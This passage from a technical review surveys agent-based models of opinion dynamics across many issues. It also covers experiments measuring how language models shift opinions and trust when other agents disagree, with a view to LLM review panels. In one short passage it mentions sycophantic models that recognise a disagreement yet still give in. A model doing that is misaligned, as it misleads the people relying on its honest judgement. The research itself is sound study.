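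The result reverses if agreement on any one issue is enough for two agents to interact. The chance that a random pair can do so then rises from 19% with one issue to 88% with ten (1 − 0.81¹⁰). In the simulations, these agents reached complete consensus for every number of issues from two to ten.

Between these extremes, agreement on one issue widens an agent's tolerance on the others by some factor. With a factor of 2.5, the number of clusters fell from 3.9 on one issue to 1.6 on four, then rose to 850 on ten. A few extra issues gave agents more chances to agree, but many extra issues gave them too many chances to disagree beyond their tolerance. With a factor of 4.75, the group stayed at or very near consensus up to ten issues.

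Adding issues can also make a group look more fragmented even when the discussion hasn't changed. When Tan and Cheong treated two issues as completely separate, 200 agents formed three clusters on one issue and four on the other, which makes twelve clusters when both issues are counted together. A panel that counts distinct score sheets could make the same mistake, so it should also check each criterion separately.

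Consensus also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In another set of simulations, Tan and Cheong had 50 agents discuss two or three issues and represented the truth as an extra agent that never moves. Very tolerant agents converged quickly on the middle of the scale. They found the truth when it was at 0.45 on each issue, but ignored it when it was at 0.30 or 0.15. Less tolerant agents formed several clusters, and some of these reached the more extreme truths. A panel of very tolerant agents whose initial scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10 might therefore agree on about 5 for a draft that deserved 1.5.

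### More features and more options

In a model that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1997, agents also need only one thing in common to interact. Each agent has several cultural features, such as language, and each feature has several options. The probability that two neighbours interact equals the share of features they have in common. When they interact, one copies a feature on which they differ from the other. No rule pushes agents apart, but neighbours with nothing in common never interact.

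More features help the group become uniform, because neighbours have more chances to have one in common. More options per feature have the opposite effect. If each feature has q equally common options, two agents with F features share at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/q)^F. With ten options per feature, this probability is 19% for two features and 65% for ten features.

Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani, in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence*, simulated the model on square grids with up to 150 agents on a side. They used a parameter q to set the variety of options. With ten features, one culture took over almost the entire grid as long as q was below about 300. Above that, the grid abruptly broke into many small regions. With only two features the change was gradual. (Castellano and colleagues call the nearly uniform outcome "culturally polarized", which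 is close to the opposite of what polarisation usually means.)

When the agents stand in a line, simulations suggest that they come to share one culture if there are more features than options, and split into fragments if there are fewer. Lanchier (2012) proved part of this in *The Axelrod Model for the Dissemination of Culture Revisited*. With two features and two options, the regions of shared culture keep growing. When options sufficiently outnumber features, the line freezes into short fragments. With five features and 20 options, the average fragment contains fewer than 1.4 agents.

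By this rule, the scoring scale could matter as much as the number of criteria. For a panel with twenty criteria, scores from 0 to 10 give eleven options per criterion, which favours uniformity, while scores from 0 to 100 give 101, which favours fragmentation. The comparison is loose because Axelrod's model treats a 7 and an 8 as no more alike than a 1 and a 9, and because the members of a panel all read one another instead of being arranged in a line.

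### When more issues bring agents closer, and when they push them apart

More issues can help a group agree if the issues compete for a fixed budget. Lorenz (2005), in *Continuous opinion dynamics of multidimensional allocation problems under bounded confidence*, simulated 200 agents who each propose how to divide a sum of money among two to eight departments. Agents compromise only with others whose whole proposal lies within a fixed distance of their own. With more departments, a smaller distance limit was enough to bring more than 150 agents into one cluster. This happened both when all agents heard each other at once and when they met in random pairs, although each added department helped less than the one before.

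The number of small clusters outside the majority grew too. Both effects occur because the shares must add up to 1. A random proposal's typical distance from an equal split falls from 0.41 with two departments to 0.31 with eight, because large shares become rare. But the distance for a proposal that gives everything to one department rises from 0.71 to 0.94. In some of Lorenz's simulations with eight departments and low limits, a few extreme agents started further from every other agent than the limit allowed.

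A panel that scores each criterion separately has no such budget, since a high mark for clarity doesn't force a low mark for accuracy. Lorenz expected weaker effects in that case, and the effect may even reverse, judging by the distances between agents. If opinions on each issue are random numbers between 0 and 1, the typical distance between two agents grows from 0.58 with two issues to 1.15 with eight. For budgets, it shrinks from 0.58 to 0.44. A fixed limit on distance would therefore exclude more agents as separate criteria were added. If agents instead considered their average gap per criterion, the typical gap would stay the same for any number of criteria.

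Distance matters more when agents who are far apart also repel each other. In *Polarization in Attraction-Repulsion Models*, Cornacchia, Singer and Abbe (2020) study agents who move towards each other if they are within a threshold distance, and otherwise move apart along the line that joins them, towards the limits of the scale. Cornacchia and colleagues proved that, on a single issue, any finite group ends either in consensus or divided between the two extremes.

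Cornacchia and colleagues then simulated two issues, so the possible opinions form a square. With a threshold of 1, the agents gathered at a mild position inside the square, but with a threshold of 0.5, a large group divided about equally among all four corners. They infer that agents would behave similarly with more issues, where the square becomes a hypercube, but they report no simulations with more than two. Twenty issues would give more than a million corners, so ten agents would probably end up with ten different combinations of extreme opinions, neither moderating nor forming factions.

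Camps appear at all four corners because opponents keep the opinions they share. For example, an agent at (0, 0) and another at (0, 1) agree on the first issue and disagree completely on the second. The line between them runs along the edge of the square, and both are already at its ends, so repulsion cannot move them. In the weighted model of Mintz and colleagues, enemies in this position would come to disagree on the first issue too, which is why that model's factions oppose each other on everything.

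### How separate issues align along one axis

Political opinions on different issues often align along a single left-right axis. In *An agent-based model of multi-dimensional opinion dynamics and opinion alignment*, Schweighofer, Garcia and Schweitzer (2020) try to explain how such an axis could arise from random opinions. They compare two agents by the angle between their arrows, as in the learning-agent model, but here each arrow represents an agent's opinions rather than its hidden weights. An angle below 90° means the agents agree more than they disagree.

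In the first version of the model, two agents turn towards each other if the angle between them is small enough, and otherwise ignore each other. With two issues, 2,500 agents ended up along one line, pointing in opposite directions. But this outcome was fragile, and with 28 issues it became very unlikely. Random directions in 28 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with about two-thirds of the angles within 11° of 90°. A generous angle limit therefore lets almost all agents interact and reach consensus, while a strict limit lets almost none interact, so their initial diversity remains. Too few pairs start with very similar or very different views for two camps to form.

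Schweighofer and colleagues then added repulsion. Agents less than 90° apart still turn towards each other, but those more than 90° apart now turn further away. Even with 28 issues, opinions aligned along one axis, with agents at both ends. After about 400,000 steps, this axis accounted for around 60% of the variation in opinions, compared with about 4% if the issues had been unrelated.

A long agenda does not prevent this because 90° is a tipping point. A pair at 89° drifts together and a pair at 91° drifts apart, so small initial differences grow. This effect is weak near 90°, so a longer agenda may slow the process at first. Strong random changes of opinion can destroy the alignment.

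Researchers disagree about whether people respond to opponents in this way. Schweighofer and colleagues cite experiments in which people moved away from positions they opposed, and a study that found no such effect. They point out that this study tested only one issue at a time.

Issues can also align without any repulsion if they are related. In *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020) assume that an argument about one topic can also support a position on another. For two topics, agent i's opinion x on the first changes at the rate

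dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ tanh(α[xⱼ + yⱼ cos δ])

Here yⱼ is agent j's opinion on the second topic, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 when the two agents are in contact and 0 otherwise. K sets the strength of social influence. The term −xᵢ makes opinions fade towards neutral unless other agents reinforce them. The tanh function limits an extreme agent's influence, and α, the controversialness of the topics, determines how strongly even moderate agents influence others. The quantity cos δ is 0 for unrelated topics and approaches 1 as the topics become identical. Agents mostly contact others with similar views.

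In simulations with 1,000 agents, opinions on uncontroversial topics converged to a neutral consensus. Two controversial but unrelated topics split the agents into four groups, one for each combination of opinions. When the topics were related (cos δ ≈ 0.71), only the two groups with the same stance on both topics remained.

Adding a topic can make a group more divided. Baumann and colleagues added a third topic to two unrelated ones. Opinions stayed only weakly correlated when the third topic was unrelated to both, but when it was related to both, opinions on all three became almost perfectly correlated, including those on the two unrelated topics.

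Relations between topics also make consensus harder to keep. For two topics, Baumann and colleagues show that the neutral consensus breaks down when controversialness exceeds C/(1 + cos δ), where C depends on how often and how strongly agents influence one another. Extending the calculation to T equally related topics gives C/(1 + (T − 1) cos δ). (The paper's appendix gives a different formula for more than two topics, but this one follows from the paper's equations.) If the topics are only slightly related, with cos δ = 0.1, the limit falls from 0.91C for two topics to 0.34C for twenty. A long list of such topics could therefore be much easier to polarise than a short one.

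In the learning-agent model, by contrast, the random relations between issues are negative as often as positive, so their effects tend to cancel out.

Real opinions seem to lie between complete alignment and independence. Baumann and colleagues compared answers to 67 questions from a 2016 survey of American voters and found that the average correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.2. Opinions on a border wall with Mexico and on which bathrooms transgender people should use had a correlation of 0.44. Opinions on a health care law and on whether voting is a duty were divided but almost uncorrelated. The survey does not record who talked to whom or how opinions changed, so it cannot show whether social influence produced these patterns.

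### Why cross-cutting opinions weaken factions

Two agents have cross-cutting opinions when they agree on one topic and disagree on another. *Ideological polarization in static networks* (Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same equation as Baumann and colleagues, but each agent keeps the same neighbours throughout. Each agent gives more weight to neighbours with similar views, and its weights always add up to 1. Neighbours on the same side of a topic strengthen an agent's conviction on it, and neighbours on the other side weaken it.

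This rule suggests why cross-cutting opinions make it harder to polarise a group on both topics. Suppose an agent favours two unrelated proposals and has four equally committed neighbours. One agrees with it on both proposals, one on only the first, one on only the second, and one on neither. The agent gives four units of attention to the neighbour who agrees on both, two to each neighbour who agrees on one, and one to the neighbour who agrees on neither, for a total of nine. On the first proposal, the two neighbours in favour pull the agent towards yes with six units (4 + 2), and the two against pull it towards no with three (2 + 1). The net pull is 3/9, or about 0.33, of the agent's attention, and it is the same on the second proposal.

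If the two mixed neighbours became a second full ally and a second full opponent, the pull would be eight units towards yes and two towards no, so the net pull would rise to 6/10, or 0.6. Mixed neighbours take up attention but add nothing to the agent's conviction overall, because they support it on one proposal and oppose it on the other.

This protection can fail if agents listen almost exclusively to those who agree with them on everything. Neighbours who agree with them on only some topics then have little influence, and the group can still split into four camps. The protection also weakens when topics are related, because agents with mixed opinions then have less influence and tend to adopt one of the two consistent positions. Di Ciocco and colleagues also observed groups that divided on one topic and agreed on the other. This typically happened when the topics were unrelated and agents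 had only a moderate preference for similar neighbours. The division was usually long-lived rather than permanent.

The table shows what each model implies about a longer agenda and the assumption that leads to it. The entry for Di Ciocco and colleagues covers the relation between topics instead, because their model has only two topics.

| Model | What is varied | Effect of more issues | Assumption responsible |
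|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and colleagues | Number of issues | Weaker conviction and unrelated views | Agents only move towards what they hear, and issues share a fixed amount of discussion |
| Mintz and colleagues | Weights and number of issues | Fewer factions and more pluralism if importance is spread evenly | Similar agents copy each other, and dissimilar agents abandon even shared opinions |
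| Tan and Cheong, strict version | Number of issues | Fragmentation | Agents must agree on every issue before they interact |
| Tan and Cheong, lenient version | Number of issues | Consensus | Agreement on one issue is enough |
| Axelrod's model, as studied by Castellano and colleagues and Lanchier | Features, and options per feature | More features favour uniformity; more options favour fragments | Any shared feature allows contact, and contact only makes agents more alike |
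| Lorenz | Number of budget items | Easier majority agreement, but more isolated extremists | Shares must add up to a fixed total |
| Cornacchia and colleagues | One issue or two | Camps at every corner, or consensus if the threshold is high | Distant agents repel each other but keep the opinions they share |
| Schweighofer and colleagues, without repulsion | Two issues or 28 | Two camps become very unlikely | Almost all pairs start about equally far apart |
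| Schweighofer and colleagues, with repulsion | Number of issues | Two camps still form along one axis | Agents who mostly disagree move further apart |
| Baumann and colleagues | Number of topics and how related they are | A linking topic can align two unrelated ones | Arguments on one topic carry over to related topics |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | Relation between two topics | Unrelated topics allow cross-cutting opinions, which weaken factions | Mixed neighbours support an agent on one topic and oppose it on the other |

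## What changes when agents also learn whom to trust

In the learning-agent model, an agent hears a neighbour's opinion and moves towards it, however often the two have disagreed before. In its successor, which Caticha and colleagues published in October 2026, each agent also keeps an estimate of how reliable every other agent is. It moves towards the opinions of agents it trusts and away from those of agents it distrusts. Groups of such agents split into two hostile camps, even when they discuss a hundred issues.

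The same research group had worked towards this model for years. Caticha and Vicente gave each agent weights for five moral concerns and compared simulated groups with questionnaire answers from 14,250 people. Caticha, Cesar and Vicente (2015), in *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?*, derived the size of each learning step from Bayes's rule. When the model allowed for errors in communication, agents ignored dissent on issues they felt strongly about. Pereira (2020), in the thesis *Community formation in agent based models of societies*, explains that such agents produced only disorder or consensus, except in one version where the network kept communities apart. Pereira therefore added distrust. Alves and Caticha (2021), in *Frustration, glassy behavior and dynamical annealing in societies of Neural Networks*, then studied larger groups with the update rule that the 2026 model uses.

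### How trust and opinion affect each other

An agent with weights w still forms its opinion on an issue x from the sign of the weighted sum w·x. Each agent now also has a number μ for every other agent, positive for distrust and negative for trust, and one agent can trust another that distrusts it.

In each exchange, a random receiver hears a random sender's yes or no on a random issue. The receiver assumes that the issue has a right answer, which the sender either reports or reverses. Let a be the probability, in the receiver's view, that the sender's answer is right, and d the probability that the sender reverses the right answer. The receiver then expects to hear this answer with probability

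Z = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

The message is surprising when Z is low, which happens when a trusted sender disagrees with the receiver or a distrusted sender agrees with it. After each message, the receiver adjusts both its weights and its distrust in the direction that would have made the message less surprising:

w(new) = w + (F_w / γ_C) · σ · Cx,  with F_w = (1 − 2d) · g(h_w) / Z

μ(new) = μ + (F_μ / γ_V) · V,  with F_μ = (1 − 2a) · g(h_μ) / Z

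Here σ is the sender's answer, +1 or −1. C measures the receiver's uncertainty about its own weights, V measures its uncertainty about the sender, and γ_C and γ_V grow with these uncertainties. We define h_w as σ(w·x)/γ_C, which is positive if the receiver agrees with the message, and h_μ as μ/γ_V. The probabilities a and d are the areas under the standard bell curve to the left of h_w and h_μ, and g is the height of that curve.

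Since g and Z are always positive, the signs of the brackets determine the direction of change. If the receiver distrusts the sender, d is above one half, so 1 − 2d is negative and the receiver moves away from the message; if it trusts the sender, it moves toward the message. If the receiver agrees with the message, a is above one half, so 1 − 2a is negative and its distrust falls.

The table applies these formulas to a receiver with a weak opinion (h_w = ±0.5) and a firm view of the sender (h_μ = ±2).

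| Sender | Sender's answer | Change in opinion, F_w | Change in distrust, F_μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Agrees | 0.49 towards the message | −0.03 |
| Trusted | Disagrees | 1.06 towards the message | +0.07 |
| Distrusted | Agrees | 1.06 away from the message | −0.07 |
| Distrusted | Disagrees | 0.49 away from the message | +0.03 |

In the third row, the receiver moves away from an opinion it already holds because someone it distrusts shares it. Enemies do the same in the weighted model of Mintz and colleagues, but there the hostility depends only on how similar the agents currently are.

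The formulas are symmetric, so a receiver with a firm opinion who is unsure how far to trust the sender would instead revise its trust a lot and its opinion very little. An agent usually becomes more certain as it learns, so its later revisions are smaller. But if a surprise could equally well be due to an error in its opinion or in its trust, the agent becomes less certain of both. The same paper reports that a language model revises its opinions and trust in broadly this way.

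### Why the group splits in two

The effect of the rule is easiest to see when only one side learns. Alves and Caticha (2021), in *Homo Entropicus, the Emotional Agent and Societies of Neural Networks*, simulated 300 students who listened only to a teacher whose views never changed. The class split into students who trusted the teacher and learned the subject, and students who distrusted the teacher and learned nearly the opposite. Even students who knew the subject well could finish with terrible grades if they started out strongly distrusting the teacher. A neutral student's position is unstable because a little agreement leads to trust, which leads to imitation and then more agreement. In the same way, a little disagreement leads to distrust and then more disagreement.

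The class split both with one issue and with 300. However, the issues in this simulation all shared a common core, so it did not test many unrelated issues.

When everyone both sends and receives, the same loop operates between every pair. It tends to leave two camps rather than three or more, because each issue has only two answers. Suppose three camps all distrust one another. The first two both move away from the third's beliefs, which brings them to the same side. Their agreement then builds trust until they merge.

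Caticha and colleagues simulated 400 agents with 30 dimensions, five issues and no group labels. The agents started with random weights and random levels of trust, and each heard every other agent about 500 times. They ran the simulation eight times from different starting points. Before the discussion, overlaps between agents clustered around 0, with a typical spread of about 0.18. Afterwards, the pairs had split into one group with positive overlaps and one with negative overlaps, and agents almost completely trusted or distrusted each other. The rule favoured no particular division, so chance differences at the start determined each agent's camp.

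### How a short agenda limits overlap

In this model, the number of issues limits how an agent's weights can change. Each update adds a multiple of Cx to the receiver's weights. C starts as the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and it changes only along directions that the issues on the agenda span, so every change to the weights is a combination of those issues. If there are fewer issues than dimensions, some directions are perpendicular to all of the issues, and an agent's weights in those directions never change.

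To see the consequence, split each agent's weights into a part u that the agenda can change and a frozen part n. The overlap between agents i and j is then

ρ = (uᵢ·uⱼ + nᵢ·nⱼ) / (|wᵢ| |wⱼ|)

The product uᵢ·uⱼ cannot be larger in size than |uᵢ||uⱼ|. The frozen parts are random and unrelated, so their product averages out to about 0 over many pairs. Without it, the limit is

|ρ| ≤ fᵢ fⱼ,  where f = |u| / |w|

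Caticha and colleagues give this as a limit for every pair, but their formula leaves out the frozen term, so some pairs can slightly exceed the limit. The formula works well for the average size of the overlap, which was within 0.02 of the predicted value in their simulations with fewer issues than dimensions.

Suppose there are five issues in 30 dimensions and an agent's weights start with length 1. On average, a sixth of the squared length lies in the five directions that can change, so f² is 1/6 and two agents can have an overlap of at most about 0.17. As the camps form and convictions grow, u gets longer while n stays the same. If u reaches length 2, f² rises to 4/(4 + 5/6), or about 0.83. Two agents could then have an overlap of about 0.83 if they are in the same camp, or about −0.83 if they are in opposing camps. The frozen term would typically change either figure by about 0.03.

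This limit does not make the camps more moderate on the issues they discuss. The frozen part is perpendicular to every issue on the agenda, so it doesn't affect the agents' stated opinions. Two agents with an overlap of −0.83 can still disagree on all five issues. The frozen part would matter only if a new issue came up. The earlier model's formula for the chance of disagreement gives about 81% for these opponents on a random new issue, and about 19% for two agents from the same camp.

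### What happened with 100 issues

With 100 random issues in 30 dimensions, no direction is perpendicular to all of them, so the frozen part disappears and overlaps can reach 1 or −1. A longer agenda therefore lets the camps become more completely opposed, whereas in the learning-agent model it left agents with unrelated views.

Caticha and colleagues ran groups of 40 agents on such an agenda and again found polarisation. The evidence for two camps is less direct here than with five issues. They measured the average of overlap multiplied by trust, which shows that agents trusted those they agreed with, but not how many camps there were. However, they report that once there are at least as many issues as dimensions, overlaps are no longer capped, and any remaining shortfall from 1 or −1 comes from the limited number of exchanges. If every pair has an overlap close to 1 or −1, all the agents'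 weights must lie along nearly the same line, so there can be at most two camps.

A likely reason unrelated issues do not keep the camps apart is that each agent has one level of trust in each other agent, rather than a separate one for every issue. If two agents disagree about accuracy, the resulting distrust also affects how they respond to each other on clarity and originality. The learning-agent model had no such link between unrelated issues.

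Maciel and Martins (2019), in *Ideologically Motivated Biases in a Multiple Issues Opinion Model*, found a related effect with a different rule, in which agents put less trust in opinions too far from their own. When trust also depended on an agent's average opinion over many issues, the spread of individual opinions fell considerably.

Debating many issues can still delay the split. In Alves and Caticha's simulations, agents debating few issues divided quickly over whom they trusted, and their opinions divided more slowly. With many issues, opinions divided first, and both processes took longer. The group could then remain for a long time in what physicists call a frustrated state, where relations do not fit into consistent camps and, for example, a friend of a friend may be an enemy.

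In the invented panel with unrelated views, for example, agents B, C and D would all tend to distrust one another, because each pair agrees on only one of the three criteria. This could not happen with a single yes-or-no question, since at least two of any three agents must give the same answer.

A short debate might end before any camps form. If ten agents read one another's scores on twenty criteria for five rounds, each agent receives 100 judgements from every other agent, a fifth of the number in the simulations by Caticha and colleagues.

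### Differences from the learning-agent model

The two models differ in several ways at once. The table compares the longest agenda in each.

| | Vicente and colleagues, 1,000 issues | Caticha and colleagues, 100 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | None, so agents always move towards what they hear | Learned, so agents move away from those they distrust |
| Contacts | Two neighbours each on a ring of 10,000 | Anyone in a group of 40 |
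| Learning steps | Fixed size, much smaller after agreement | Larger after surprises, usually smaller as certainty grows |
| Messages each agent hears | About 1,000,000, or 1,000 per issue | About 19,500, or 195 per issue |
| Issues per dimension | 10 | 3.3 |

No experiment shows which of these differences reverses the result. The length of the discussion seems unlikely to explain it, since the camps formed after fewer messages per issue.

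Learned trust is the most obvious candidate for the cause of factions, because it makes agents move away from one another, but it may not be enough without the right learning rule. Alves and Caticha also simulated agents who learned whom to trust and could meet anyone, but who summarised all uncertainty about their weights in a single number instead of the full matrix C. With large agendas, these agents stayed in a frustrated state, where neither trust nor opinions settled into camps. The simulations leave open whether the agents would have split eventually.

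The ring may also have contributed to the earlier result. Pereira argues that models with few neighbours per agent depend on artificial bottlenecks in communication, and that many of their patterns disappear when agents have a more realistic number of contacts. A useful experiment would be to run Vicente and colleagues' learning rule in a group where everyone meets everyone, then add trust as the only change.

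### Group labels, initial trust and agreeable agents

The main purpose of the 2026 paper was to study prejudice. Caticha and colleagues gave each agent one of two arbitrary labels. Some agents then perceived more agreement than there was with senders who shared their label, and less with the others, or the reverse. Depending on the strength of this bias and how many agents had it, the researchers found four collective states:

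- two camps unrelated to the labels
- two camps that matched the labels in both trust and opinion
- trust that followed the labels while opinions did not
- a frustrated state in which agents favoured the other group

All four states also appeared with 100 issues. The one in which both trust and opinion followed the labels covered a much wider range of conditions than with five issues.

Whether camps form also depends on how much agents trust each other at the start. In Alves and Caticha's simulations, agents who all began with strong trust in one another typically reached consensus.

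Some evidence about people comes from three-judge panels in US appeals courts. In voting data that Alves and Caticha took from earlier research, a Republican appointee who sat with two Democratic appointees voted more liberally than a Democratic appointee who sat with two Republican appointees. Their model of these panels came closest to the real voting patterns when agents began by trusting judges from the other party and were confident in that trust. The match is rough, and Alves and Caticha did not try to fit the model closely to the data.

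Consensus also emerged when Caticha and colleagues made agents perceive more agreement with everyone, regardless of labels. The table of updates above shows why. Suppose a receiver with h_w = −0.5 hears a trusted sender disagree. With a shift of 1, it responds as if h_w were +0.5. It still moves towards the message, but by 0.49 instead of 1.06, and its distrust of the sender falls by 0.03 instead of rising by 0.07. The shift therefore makes each concession smaller, but it also stops disagreement from reducing trust. Widespread trust then brings opinions together. A shift in the other direction produced widespread distrust.

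This suggests that a panel of agreeable language models would be more likely to converge than to split into camps. The comparison is imperfect, because a sycophantic model may recognise a disagreement and still give in, whereas these agents underestimate how much they disagree. Caticha and colleagues ran the uniform shift only with 40 agents and five issues, and once for each combination of settings. They did not test whether the same shift would bring agents together on 100 issues.

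## How a language model revises its opinion when another agent disagrees

Some opinion models assume that an agent moves towards an opposing view, and others assume that it moves away. In the trust model of Caticha and colleagues, the agent can do either, depending on how reliable it considers the sender. Researchers can test how a language model responds by giving it an opinion, showing it another agent's view and measuring how far its opinion shifts and in which direction.

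### Sources with good and bad records

Caticha and colleagues tested their update rule in two experiments, both on GPT-5.6 Luna at a low reasoning setting. In one, the model plays an analyst who answers questions about an invented archive, such as which of two canal locks opened first. Each of six records favours one of the locks, with a split such as four to two. Another analyst then names a lock, and the prompt gives how many of 20 earlier questions that analyst answered correctly.

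The model's answer doesn't show how strong its conviction is, so the researchers measured conviction by adding records that favoured the other lock until the answer flipped. They did this once with the other analyst silent and once with the analyst's statement in the prompt. If the answer flips after three extra records in the first case and five in the second, the statement has raised the model's conviction by the equivalent of two records.

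Eleven archives produced 550 measured changes, 94.7% of which were in the predicted direction. The predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean that ranking them by size gave exactly the same order. GPT-5.6 Luna generally moved towards analysts with good records and away from those with bad ones.

The other experiment measured trust on 20 mild topics, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. The prompt contained the model's own opinion and some earlier statements by another agent, and the model estimated the chance that this agent's judgement was sound. It then made a second estimate with a new statement added to the prompt that strongly agreed or disagreed with its opinion. Of 712 changes in trust, 86.0% went in the predicted direction, and the correlation between measured and predicted changes was 0.85. Agreement tended to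 raise trust and disagreement to lower it, although the prompt never described the agent as reliable or unreliable.

Together, these responses could form the loop of disagreement and distrust that splits simulated groups into two camps, but neither experiment tested the whole loop. In the archive experiment, distrust came from a factual record. If an analyst has been wrong 20 times out of 20 on questions with two possible answers, moving away from that analyst's opinion is sound reasoning because the other answer is probably right. In the trust experiment, distrust came from disagreement alone, but the researchers didn't test whether the model then moved away from the distrusted agent's opinions. According to their rule, it would do so only if it considered the agent more likely to be wrong than right. A model might instead decide that the agent is unreliable and ignore it.

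### How far one agent moves towards another

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how five frontier models respond to disagreement when they have no record of the other agent's reliability. Opinions ran from 0 to 100. Yang varied the other agent's stated opinion, kept everything else the same and recorded the model's revised opinion. The coupling gain, γ, is the slope of the line relating the model's revised opinion to the other agent's opinion. If the revised opinion rises from 50 to 54 when the other agent's opinion rises from 40 to 60, the gain is 4/20, or 0.2. The gain is 0 if the model ignores the other agent and 1 if it adopts the other agent's opinion completely.

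All five gains were positive, and they barely changed when Yang reworded the prompt. The table also includes Yang's separate measurement of the pull of a whole group that argues in free text.

| Model | Gain from one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's written arguments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less |
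| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

To see how the gain could separate consensus from pluralism, suppose that agents combine what they hear with their starting opinion, as in the model of Friedkin and Johnsen:

xᵢ(t+1) = γ · (weighted average of the opinions agent i hears) + (1 − γ) · xᵢ(0)

If every agent gives equal weight to all agents' opinions, including its own, the gap between two agents settles at 1 − γ times its starting size, where γ is the gain. With a gain of 0.15, 85% of the gap remains, and with a gain of 0.43, 57% remains. The gap disappears as the gain approaches 1, so the model predicts pluralism when the gain is low and consensus when it is high.

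This prediction requires agents to keep returning to their starting opinions, which the models that moved most in Yang's group discussions did not do. Claude and GPT-5.5 gave their starting opinion a weight of at most 0.08 and mostly updated from their latest one. When agents update this way, any positive gain eventually brings a connected group to consensus, and the size of the gain affects only the speed. Yang therefore restricts the claim that a low gain preserves pluralism to sparse networks and to agents whose prompts keep them attached to their own view. Claude's agents did stay further apart than DeepSeek's on a sparse ring, with final spreads of 6.9 and 4.9 points, but the ranges overlapped and each model had only three runs.

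The table also shows that a model's gain from one neighbour is a poor guide to how strongly a group influences it. DeepSeek responded most to a single number and hardly at all to a group's arguments, while Claude and GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Across 15 models, the two measures had a correlation of −0.48, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). Only the group measure predicted how far whole groups converged. To predict a panel's behaviour, an experimenter should therefore measure how its members respond to several written critiques rather than to one score.

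Yang also tried a task with ratings on four scales. Most models moved about halfway towards the neighbour's rating on each scale, as they would under DeGroot's rule, which averages each criterion separately.

### Whether disagreement ever drives agents apart

Yang also checked for repulsion by confronting a strongly opinionated agent with a hostile neighbour. Suppose a group consists of two communities, and write r for an agent's tendency to move away from the other side. In Yang's equations, the gap between the communities changes in each round by a factor of

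1 + 2γrs

where s is the share of an agent's contacts that lie in the other community. With γ = 0.3, r = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the gap grows by 15% per round. If r is −0.5, so that agents move towards the other side, the gap shrinks by 15%. At r = 0 it stays the same.

In all five frontier models, r was zero or negative. The growing gap appeared only in the simulated surrogate, a set of equations that stands in for the agents, in which Yang could set a positive r by hand. Even agents prompted to have a confirmation bias mostly held their positions, and the gap between their communities ended at 102% to 109% of its starting size.

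The result for Llama-3.1-70B, one of the open models that Yang added later, fits this picture less well. Its group pull was −0.10, meaning it moved slightly away from the group's arguments. Yang counts it among the models that resist influence. Telling whether the value differs from zero would require repeated measurements of this model.

These results are compatible with the archive experiment. Yang's neighbours were hostile but had no record of being wrong, whereas the analysts who repelled GPT-5.6 Luna had demonstrably bad records. Disagreement alone seems to draw a model toward the other agent's opinion or leave it unmoved. This suggests that showing critics on a panel one another's past errors could have a very different effect from showing them only one another's scores.

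### Pulls that do not come from other agents

An agent may also change its opinion for reasons unrelated to what it hears. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add such a reason to the averaging rule. When agent i hears one neighbour j, its opinion changes by

xᵢ(k+1) − xᵢ(k) = α[xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)] + βᵢ[bᵢ − xᵢ(k)]

The first term is the pull of the neighbour. The second is the pull of a hidden anchor bᵢ, an opinion that the agent never states but keeps returning to. If the anchor is the same as the starting opinion, this is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule again, and agents stay within the range of their starting opinions. If the anchor lies outside that range, agents' opinions can move outside it too, which averaging does not allow.

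In the experiment, three copies of a model were arranged in a ring and diagnosed a disease from its symptoms. Over five rounds, each agent reread its own last answer and one neighbour's, then revised the probabilities it gave to its top five diagnoses. Pokharel and Dantu ran 30 discussions per model and checked whether any agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value. This happened in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

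The anchor equation predicted new runs well only for Llama, explaining 44% of the variation in the agents' steps, compared with about 5% for the averaging rules. For gpt-oss-20b, it did worse than guessing the average step. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the strong result comes from one model and one task, and that they inferred the anchor from the answers instead of finding it inside the model. Leaving the range did not make the agents more accurate, since Llama's groups were right in 43% of runs and the others in 57%.

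The agents may also have overshot because they took one another's agreement as fresh evidence, as agents do in Martins's model. In one Llama run on a case of COVID, the agents began with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability of the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93. A probability of 0.60 amounts to odds of 3 to 2. If each of the five rounds multiplies those odds by 3/2, as a new hint of the same strength would, the probability rises to 0.92. The close match may be a coincidence, and the agents may simply have grown more confident each time they answered the same question. Having the agents reconsider alone would help to separate these explanations.

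*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) splits opinion changes into the part due to the other agent and the parts due to three kinds of bias. Two copies of a model discussed one of twelve topics for five rounds, starting from assigned opinions between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement). Each topic had a positive and a negated form, for example that climate change is, or is not, an important issue. Comparing the answers to both forms helps distinguish a model with a real view, which should reverse its answer when the statement is negated, from one that tends to agree with any statement.

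The largest influence was usually topic bias, a pull towards the model's existing opinion on the subject. On its own, it explained more of the movement than any other factor in all six models. The other agent's opinion was generally the second largest influence. It matched or exceeded topic bias in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but Brockers and colleagues point out that these two models also changed their opinions least, so the comparison partly reflects how weak their biases were. The tendency to agree with any statement was strong in Llama-3.1-8B, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and reversed in Qwen2.5-7B. The third bias, a pull towards whatever the first speaker initially said, explained very little.

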